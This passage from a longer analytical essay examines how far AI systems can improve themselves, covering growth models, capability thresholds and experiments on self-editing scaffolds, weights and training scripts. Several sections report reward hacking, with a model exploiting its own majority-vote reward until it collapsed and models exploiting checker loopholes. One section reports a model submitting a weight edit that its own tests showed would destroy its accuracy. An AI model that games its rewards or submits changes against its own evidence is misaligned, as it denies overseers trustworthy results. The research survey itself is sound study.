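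Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them. If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual model still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

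A small seed can run only a few copies of itself, so coordinating them is unlikely to be its main problem. But it still has to wait for its experiments to finish, and extra copies would not shorten an experiment whose steps have to happen in order.

### Adding up the feedback

Real systems have more than one feedback path, and the strength of each can change. Cunningham and colleagues handle this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed.

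Their basic model has two paths from algorithmic efficiency to further improvements in it. One is direct, since existing methods can make new ones easier or harder to find. The other goes through the AI's ability, because better algorithms make a more capable AI and a more capable AI finds more improvements. To get the total, they multiply the elasticities along each path and add the paths together:

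Feedback strength = (efficiency → new improvements) + (efficiency → ability) × (ability → new improvements)

If the total is above 1, growth speeds up by itself. If it is below 1, growth slows down.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises ability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in ability brings 0.8% more improvements. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows. If a 1% rise in ability brought 1.4% more improvements instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case in which the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through AI researchers contributes λ.

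Because the effects along a path multiply, one weak link can make the whole path weak. An AI might become far more capable and still find few improvements because it has no compute for experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about the loop from better AI to better research and back. A better AI may not be better at the part of research that limits progress, and more research may not lead to better AI. We therefore can't infer what growth to expect just from the existence of a loop.

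The total can also fall as the system improves. One cause is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, where the parts of the process that the AI can't improve hold back the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at whatever the AI can't yet improve.

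A large company can also use the money a better AI earns to buy more compute and data. Davidson and colleagues include this economic feedback alongside the feedback between areas of research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A modest seed would lack most of this feedback, because it doesn't control other industries and can't buy more chips unless it earns money or persuades somebody to invest. It has to raise its feedback strength above 1 by improving its own algorithms. According to a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, even the largest laboratories have probably not done this yet.

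### Why the starting point matters

Under the growth law, a weak system eventually gets as far as a strong one, but takes longer. With *r* = 2, for example, a system that starts with a tenth of the ability takes ten times as long to reach infinity. The growth rate depends on a power of *A*, which is positive however small *A* is, so no system is too weak to improve itself under this law.

Ord replaces the power with a general function, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), and *f* can then have thresholds and ceilings. Here is an invented example:

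*f*(*A*) = *A*(*A* − 1)(10 − *A*)/10

Below 1, the middle factor is negative, so ability falls. Between 1 and 10, all the factors are positive, so ability rises. At 10, it stops rising.

A small difference at the start can determine whether a system improves or declines. For example, if one system starts at 0.9 and another at 1.1, the weaker one falls to 0.5 in about two and a half months and keeps declining towards zero. The stronger one reaches 2 after two months and 9 after three, then levels off just below 10.

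*f* would be negative if a system's changes to itself did more harm than good on average, as EURISKO's changes to its own control code did. But people can keep a backup and discard bad changes, so a system below the threshold would more likely stall without outside help than get worse.

A little outside help near such a threshold can keep gains from dying out. In the example, the system at 0.9 loses about 0.08 a month. If its engineers contributed 0.09 a month, it would slowly climb past 1 and could then keep improving without them. A system that started near zero would need about 0.24 a month, because the losses are largest about halfway to the threshold. In a model without a threshold, the same help would only save some time.

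Under Ord's positivity condition, a system can grow without limit only if *f* is above zero at every level from its starting point upwards. The system that starts at 0.9 fails this condition immediately, and the one that starts at 1.1 fails it when it reaches 10.

Ord lists many possible causes of a ceiling, including the limits of intelligence itself, the hardware, the type of algorithm and the training data. He ends with the one most relevant to a modest seed, which is that the ascent may stall earlier "due to limitations inherent in the starting AI." Suppose *f* were negative between 3 and 4 but positive on either side, up to a ceiling at 10. A seed that started at 2 would stop at 3, while one that started at 5 would go on to 10. The weaker system could therefore get stuck after improving itself for a while, even though both follow the same law.

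We can't use the equation to find the threshold for real AI, or to tell whether there is one. Yudkowsky tried to narrow the range. Evolution produced human intelligence with only mutation, recombination and selection, so in principle a design process needn't be intelligent. But evolution needed a huge number of attempts, 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms by his simple estimate. At the other extreme, he imagines an AI as good as the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies, that explores computer science further than people ever have. If even that AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

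There is a lot of room between these two. An AI could be less intelligent than human engineers but make many more changes, and search much more efficiently than evolution. It could also use each improvement straight away. Evolution couldn't do this, since the intelligence of *Homo erectus* wasn't used to choose the next mutations. This is Yudkowsky's case for a fairly low threshold.

His case for a high threshold is that mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice. If so, people have to do nearly all the work until the AI is good enough to do real computer science. His median guess was that the threshold is far above an improved compiler or genetic algorithm and well below the fast von Neumann. He said he based this mostly on ignorance, which seems fair, because we can't infer much about a small language model from limits as extreme as his.

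### How long each round takes

The equations so far model improvement as continuous, but it comes in rounds. Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone that is too close to its loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second long, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI development, a step can take months or years.

For example, suppose *f*(*A*) = *A*² and ability starts at 1. In the continuous version, ability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system instead improves in rounds of one unit each, adding *A*² to its ability at the end of each round, it has only reached 2 by then. The next four rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is always finite.

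The same is true whenever a round has a minimum length. If each round takes at least a week, a system can complete at most 52 in a year, and 52 finite gains have a finite total, however large each one is. A vertical asymptote would need infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

On paper, ability can reach infinity in a finite time if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take twice as long as the first. The gains don't have to grow, because adding one unit each round is enough to pass any level. But if the second round takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long as the first, the fourth 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord proves that, in general, ability reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to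 a finite number and the gains add up to an infinite one.

He illustrates it with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of speeding up the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. But each doubling needs new chips, and a factory can't make them in an arbitrarily short time.

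Fermi's pile also shows how much the length of a round matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons came out after a delay. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold, change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

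This problem is worse for a seed with little compute. A training run that takes a day on 1,000 chips would take almost three years on one, even if the model fit in that chip's memory. To keep its rounds short, the seed has to train very small models or leave its weights unchanged, and both choices limit what it can learn from each round.

In a path Ord considers plausible, progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, then levels off as the system approaches a ceiling. A system can go very far this way without a vertical asymptote. If AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would still fit into each year.

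### What a few rounds can and can't tell us

Ord warns that measuring a small system's feedback strength over a few rounds isn't enough to predict its later growth unless we already know the shape of *f*. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, and weak returns in one stretch can be followed by strong ones later, or the other way round.

The threshold example shows how misleading a local measurement can be. Its feedback strength falls from almost 12 at *A* = 1.1 to 2.75 at *A* = 2, exactly 1 at 5.5, and about −1.9 at 8. Someone who measured it early and assumed it was constant would predict an explosion, but the system never gets past 10. A measured strength above 1 is still some evidence of further acceleration. Ord suggests also looking at how the strength has been changing and how far the generation time can still fall.

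A growth rate can keep rising without producing a vertical asymptote, where growth would become infinite in a finite time. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

The value of *r* also depends on the scale used to measure ability. When ability grows exponentially on one scale, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has an *r* of 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second, as we saw with chess ratings. Ord shows that the choice of scale has less effect on whether growth reaches infinity, because if a number rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

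Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the average number of tasks an AI completes between mistakes has no maximum. That number is about 100 at 99% accuracy, about 1,000 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%. On this scale, an AI that stopped making mistakes on one kind of task would appear to have gone through a singularity, even though it could still be poor at everything else.

The sign of *f*, however, is the same on any scale that ranks systems in the same order, because a change that makes a system better on one such scale makes it better on all of them. Thresholds and ceilings therefore occur at the same systems on every such scale. This makes the questions of whether a modest seed can improve itself at all, and at what level it would stop, better defined than the question of whether its growth is exponential.

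## How capable must a system be before its changes to itself help?

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have had descendants more complex than their ancestors. He conjectured that an automaton below some critical size can only build simpler automata, so "complication is degenerative", while one above that size can build automata at least as complex as itself, and the process "can become explosive". In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote these passages and propose a similar threshold for AI.

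Von Neumann had no measure of complexity, but he designed a machine that would be above the threshold. One part builds any machine from a description, another copies descriptions, a controller runs both, and a tape describes all three. The machine copies the tape, builds a new machine from the description and attaches the copy to it. If a random change to the tape damages the description of a basic part, the offspring can't reproduce. If it alters the description of some additional part, later generations inherit the change, so they can become more complex.

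A machine can copy itself without being any good at choosing changes, but a seed system has to reach the level at which its changes to itself do more good than harm.

### Models that rewrite their own code and weights

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, looked for this in scaffold code. They wrote a short improver that takes a program, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new version by how well it improved programs for a separate task, predicting the labels of ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabelled.

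The average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. The original improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), because GPT-4 tended to write complicated solutions that ran out of time. The starting score was therefore a poor predictor of which model would improve.

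GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas, such as using a genetic algorithm, but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. One type of change replaced random bits of text, with a small chance of altering each line. Short puzzle programs often still worked after this, but the longer improver was more likely to break. The score came from the puzzle programs, so damage to the improver might not lower it.

Those models are old now, and the experiment never changed their weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues let newer open models edit their weights directly. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B). Each model could overwrite most of its weights with code and compare the edited version with the original on the same maths problems. It couldn't use gradients, the calculations that ordinary training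 uses to adjust weights.

| Model | Share of its code that ran | Tests of its edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10% | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4B | 88% | 17 | Withdrew all its edits |
| 9B | 63% | 18 | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 75% | 5 | Withdrew a failing edit |
| 27B, second session | 88% | 15 | Submitted an edit that raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% |

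The 9B model could edit itself and test the result, but it submitted the edit despite its test results. In later sessions, the 27B model also got the result of a check on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit. Its best edit then raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Fewer answers ran out of space after the edit, whereas before it one answer had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

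This is a real improvement, but it hasn't compounded yet, since every session started from the original weights. Five of the first eight sessions with the extra check also ended in no change. The comparison between model sizes isn't quite even, because the smaller models had only one session each on their own weights. The 27B model had the same token limit per answer as the smaller models in only one session, and it withdrew its edit in that session. The results suggest that the ability grows with model size, but they don't show exactly where the threshold is.

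The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics chip. So a system with very little compute can be above the threshold, as long as someone else has done the pretraining.

### Judging answers and producing them

A model that trains on its own answers has to tell the good ones from the bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how well it does this with the generation-verification gap:

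Gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right and keeps the 50 it rates highest. If 25 of those are right, their accuracy is 50%, a gap of 10 points over the model's overall accuracy. Training on the kept answers can move the model towards 50%. If the model judged at random, about 20 of the 50 would be right, so the gap would be about zero and the model would have nothing to learn from its ratings.

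The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question in two sets of maths problems. For small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, they report a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging the answers. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. With some methods of judging, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, and each tenfold increase in compute appeared to add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they still make are harder to spot.

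Even the result for small models depends on the method. In another of the paper's tables, Qwen-2 0.5B has a gap of 3.4 points when the researchers ask it to label each answer correct or incorrect and use the probability it assigns to "correct". The gap is below one point with two methods that make the model reason first. So a weak model may have some ability to judge answers, which only certain methods bring out.

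On sudoku, the benefit appeared more abruptly as models got larger. On four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained essentially nothing from judging their own solutions. The 72B model got only 8.8% of its solutions right, but about 26% of the ones it kept after judging them were right. Checking a sudoku is easier than solving one, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained even one point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

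Models above the threshold didn't keep improving for long. When models from 7B to 72B trained repeatedly on their own selected answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The 7B model's answers also became less varied, perhaps because it couldn't recognise unusual but correct answers.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) estimates that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy before training on its own answers gives it more useful signal than noise. The experiments trained Gemma 3 models on their own judged answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles, where some people always tell the truth and others always lie. The 1B model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4B model's rose by 31.2% of its starting value. The estimate comes from a few sizes of one model on one kind of puzzle, so the threshold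 could easily be different for other tasks.

### Two models of the same size

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can improve itself. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine numbers into a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

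Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in successful attempts, so it had much less to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, the researchers first trained Llama on worked examples that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the habits. Examples with blank or meaningless reasoning left Llama at about 30–35%, so giving the model more room to think wasn't enough.

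Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of maths text also brought Llama up to Qwen's level when the text contained the habits, but similar text without them did little. That is a tiny amount by pretraining standards, so a seed just short of a threshold might need very little outside help. Llama still needed help from two other models, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the worked examples, and a much larger Qwen model rewrote the maths text.

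Using an improvement can also be harder than writing it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested seven models on both writing and using scaffold updates, such as saved instructions for a type of task. Updates written by weak models helped about as much as those written by strong ones. But weak models gained little from any updates, because they often failed to load or follow the instructions. Qwen3-32B loaded them 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. Mid-level models gained the most, since the strongest were already close to the highest score they could get.

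GPT-3.5, by contrast, had trouble writing the improvements. The type of change may explain the difference, since a small mistake can stop a program working, while clumsily worded instructions can still be useful. *PACE* (2026), a method for small models, tests changes to an agent's control code before adopting them because such changes are riskier than changes to its prompts.

### The introspection threshold

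Zhang and colleagues think the missing ability is introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes to itself. They conjecture that a system needs introspection to keep improving itself without human help, because otherwise errors accumulate and progress stalls. In their view, nobody has shown that current language models have this ability in full.

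Their formal argument starts from Kleene's recursion theorem (1938), which shows that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it, much as von Neumann's machine uses its tape. They use the theorem to construct a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor. They prove that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program.

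They also prove a converse, that a system must contain a complete description of itself if it can write anything into any part of itself and keep that ability afterwards. The proof assumes that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system works out its own edits.

But a system can improve itself without being able to make every possible change. GPT-4 improved its scaffold without access to its weights. The 27B model improved itself even though it was barred from editing several of its layers. A system could also write a training program for a better successor without a description of its own weights. People set up all these loops, and the gains haven't lasted, but Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't show that a complete self-description would make the gains last.

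The right architecture isn't enough either. In the proof that the program can reach any other program, it accepts every change and works through the possibilities in order. Such a program could be short and not at all intelligent, and it would pass through enormous numbers of useless programs with no way to recognise a good one.

It is also odd that Zhang and colleagues class systems that change by blind mutation as below the threshold. Von Neumann's self-copying machine could evolve this way, and human intelligence did.

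Another of their theorems says that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. This rules out a perfect judge of improvements, but a system can still test particular changes on particular tasks. By their own account, the introspection threshold is a conjecture and their results don't guarantee better performance. Their proofs concern a system's access to its own code, whereas in the experiments with language models the difficulty seems to be choosing good changes once the system has that access.

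### How accepted mistakes add up

A self-improving loop has to propose changes and decide which ones to keep. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes, of which 10 would help and 90 would do harm, all by the same amount. If it keeps 80% of the helpful changes and 20% of the harmful ones, it keeps 8 good changes and 18 bad ones, so it gets worse. If 30 of the 100 would help, it keeps 24 good changes and 14 bad ones, so it improves. At these rates, it breaks even when 20 would help.

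More generally:

Average effect of a proposal = *p* × *a* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *h*

Here *p* is the share of proposals that would help, *a* is the chance of keeping a helpful one and *b* is the chance of keeping a harmful one. The average gain is *g* and the average harm is *h*. A stronger model can do better by proposing helpful changes more often or by judging proposals more accurately.

Changes to the improver can alter these rates. Suppose 22 of every 100 proposals would help, so the system keeps about 18 good changes and 16 bad ones and improves slowly. If it then accepts a change that raises *b* from 20% to 25%, it keeps about 20 bad changes from the next 100 proposals and starts to decline. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that poor feedback can make errors accumulate from round to round in this way.

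*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026; a different method with the same name) measured how many bad changes small models accept. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. A separate model proposed changes to their prompts, and the usual rule kept any change that raised the score on 40 problems. Tests on 120 new problems then showed whether each change had really helped.

In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. Of the changes the usual rule accepted, 30–42% brought no real gain, including 10–33% that did harm. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them brought no gain. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. With hundreds of comparisons on the same 40 problems, some changes will look good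 by luck.

ZayxShawn's alternative treats each decision as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. It counts only problems that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The stake grows by half when the new version is right and shrinks by half when the old one is. The system adopts the change only if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins at the fastest. A change with no benefit has at most a 5% chance of ever being adopted.

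With this test, the 1.5B and 3B models kept the one large improvement and nothing else. When no real gain was available, they accepted almost no changes and their performance stayed the same. But the test can miss small improvements. When the available gain was 18 points, the 1.5B model gained 14.

### Does an outside checker lower the bar?

In the example with 100 proposals, suppose a checker cuts *b* from 20% to 2%. The system with only ten helpful proposals now keeps eight of them and about two harmful ones. The break-even point falls from 20 helpful proposals in 100 to between two and three, so a system can still improve when far fewer of its proposals are helpful.

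The severity of the mistakes matters too. If each harmful change did five times as much damage as a helpful one did good, the two that got through would outweigh the eight good ones. Damage on that scale is quite possible, since one edit took the 9B model's accuracy to zero.

Most of the evidence from language models suggests that a better checker helps. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank checkers from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's assessment of itself, and find that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement goes with the strongest checkers. Song and colleagues found that the gap widened when a more capable model judged the same answers, though a seed system that relies on a stronger judge is getting outside help.

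Without a sound checker, early gains can be misleading. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, describes work in which a model rewarded itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model improved at first, but after prolonged training it exploited the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed.

An outside checker can have faults too. In an early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, the scoring code didn't handle predictions in an unexpected format, and one program got an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a working platform where a language model was supposed to check that training data was diverse enough. In the configuration in use, the check took no account of imbalance in the data, and no error message revealed this.

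*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, concludes that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find an error and exploit it repeatedly. Occasional random mistakes mostly slow learning, but a model that finds a loophole can get better at exploiting it. The review also finds that even sparse outside checks can rescue training that relies on a model's own rewards. This is encouraging for a small seed system, which may need to run its tests only occasionally.

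A checker can't come up with good changes, however. An automatic rule could have blocked the 9B model's disastrous edit, but the model would still have had nothing better to submit. If none of a system's proposals would help, even a perfect checker can only stop the system from getting worse.

### Is the threshold sharp or gradual?

The level at which models start to benefit varies a lot from one type of change to another.

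| Type of change | Little or no gain, or a loss | Clear gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting scaffold code | GPT-3.5, Mixtral | GPT-4 | Zelikman and colleagues |
| Selecting its own sudoku solutions | Qwen-2 up to 7B | Qwen-2 72B | Song and colleagues |
| Training on its own puzzle answers | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* |
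| Editing its own weights | Qwen3.5 up to 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Fan and colleagues |

Some of these jumps look sharp partly because the researchers tested so few model sizes. Nobody knows, for example, what a 15B model would have done in the weight-editing experiment. The relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, which suggests that the ability to judge answers grows gradually, at least in maths. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their threshold is sharp.

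A gradual change in ability can still lead to very different outcomes. If a system's proposals and judgement improve smoothly, the average effect of its changes goes smoothly from harmful to helpful. But a system just above the point where the average effect is zero will then tend to improve, while one just below it will tend to get worse unless a strict checker prevents this, as in the earlier equation with a threshold.

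How capable a system must be also depends on how many attempts it gets. GPT-3.5 failed on average, but about one run in eight produced a gain of at least 3%. Running 25 copies and reliably picking the best would probably have yielded an improvement. A seed could do the same, but each round would take about 25 times the compute, and it would need a checker that could tell a real gain from a lucky score.

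## How far have self-improving programs got before the gains ran out?

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody knows how to prove that about a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

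Their system changes only its scaffold. It starts with one simple coding agent, made of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but leaving every agent some chance.
2. Use logs of the parent's attempts at the tasks to propose one new feature.
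3. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, put it in the archive and test it on 50 more. The best agents go on to another 140.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible engineering, such as viewing a few lines instead of a whole file, making several attempts and choosing the best, and trying again if the agent had edited only the test files.

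The improver got better too, though this explains only part of the gain. In a control run, the original agent made all the edits, and the best score still reached 39%. So 19 of the 30 points gained didn't need a better improver, but the other 11 may have. About 51% of the agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the control run, which is more direct evidence that the improver got better. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the control.

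The archive mattered even more than the better improver. When the system kept only its latest agent, it reached just 23%, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder.

People supplied the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents. They also wrote the prompt that asked for new features, and that prompt included the hidden tests for the task the agent had attempted. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs by hand and found no agent that had hard-coded the answers.

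After 80 rounds, the system did about as well as an open-source agent that people had designed around the same model. That agent solved 51% of the same tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the system would have surpassed it in a longer run.

The finished scaffold sometimes helped other models even more. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% on SWE-bench with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the improved one. But the scaffold from the Polyglot run, which used OpenAI's o3-mini for the exercises, raised two Claude models' scores by only about one point each.

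### Letting the improver edit itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine has several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while it works on a task.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a more basic change by letting the agent, called a hyperagent, rewrite the procedure for proposing features along with everything else in its scaffold. In the original system, that procedure was fixed and suited only programming. Getting better at the tasks also helped with self-modification because both were programming, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code.

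The hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine on programming and much better on other tasks. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the original had a median score of zero and the hyperagents reached 71%. But the starting agent had scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

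Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the improvers separately. They took improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics, kept each one fixed for 50 rounds, and had it build agents to grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. The median agent reached 63% accuracy, while the original improver's median was zero. The developed improvers had learned to record scores over time and keep notes on what had worked, which is useful for almost any task. This is the clearest evidence so far that a program can get better at improving programs and apply that skill to new work.

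The advantage shrank when the runs were longer and the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with the earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the better improver saved time but may not have raised the level the system could reach. A human-written grader scored 67%, and a run that started from it reached 70%.

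### Better algorithms and training scripts

In AlphaEvolve, a system for improving algorithms that Google presented in 2025, Gemini models write variations on a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the starting point for more variations. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of its results that matter for AI development. A kernel is a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip, and AlphaEvolve made an important one used in Gemini's training 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

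If that kernel took up a twentieth of the training time, for example, a 23% speed-up would shorten training by only about 1%. AlphaEvolve benefits only when Google uses the saved time to train a better Gemini model and then uses that model in the search. Each round takes months and needs a large company's data centres.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch has a much shorter cycle. An AI agent edits the script that trains a language model about the size of GPT-2, trains the model for five minutes on one H100 graphics chip, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but he said they weren't groundbreaking research. Many adjusted numerical settings, and some even changed the random seed, which determines the program's random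 choices.

Autoresearch shows that one chip is enough for useful research on small models. But the agent was far more capable than the model it was training. A model the size of GPT-2 can't plan experiments, so it can't run the next round of research. For the system to improve itself, the improvements would have to work on a model large enough to do the research.

### What $10,000 of automated research bought

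The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 90 seconds in 2026. Contributors publish every improvement, so researchers can compare agents with people.

In July 2026, METR (2026) used it to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people catch up with an agent that makes more progress on smaller budgets, and beyond which people do better. METR drew on interviews with two leading contributors and other estimates to put the cost of a 1% speed-up at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

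METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of compute, and started them from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again. The two strongest models did better:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real speed-up | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
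| Horizon if a 1% speed-up costs people $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's main estimate is that $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The lower rows of the table show how much the horizon depends on this estimate. METR thinks its setup wasted money, since experiments took 70–90% of most budgets, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced much larger gains.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas. The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying how long each training step took. Other changes were too fragile, such as one that stopped updating part of the network just before it reached the target loss. The maintainer called the models' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

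The older models stopped improving almost immediately, while the newer ones kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain, so an improvement that once cost another $1,000 would later cost another $4,000.

### Models that set their own problems

Absolute Zero and R-Zero change a model's weights without problems or answers written by people. In Absolute Zero, a model writes short programs and puzzles about them, such as what a program will output for a given input. A code interpreter runs each program to find the correct answer. The same model then tries to solve the puzzles, and reinforcement learning updates its weights. The model also earns a reward for writing puzzles that it solves only some of the time, because it learns nothing from puzzles it always or never solves.

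R-Zero alternately trains two copies of one model. The Challenger learns to write questions that are hard for the Solver, and the Solver learns to answer them. Liu and colleagues point out that this trains the model both to create tasks and to solve them. So part of the improver gets better, but the training algorithm and reward rules, which people wrote, stay fixed.

R-Zero has no interpreter to check its maths questions, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's answers are split about evenly, but the most common answer is least reliable on those questions. As the questions get harder, the Solver therefore trains on more wrong answers. Most of R-Zero's gain came in the first of its three rounds. Song and colleagues' models also ran out of useful signal within two or three rounds.

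Absolute Zero avoids this problem because its interpreter gives correct answers. But it can train only on problems that a program can check, and larger base models gained more from the method.

### Why automated search finds the easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples, where each apple is a possible improvement. The robot picks quickly, but it can reach only the lower branches, however long it works.

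If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

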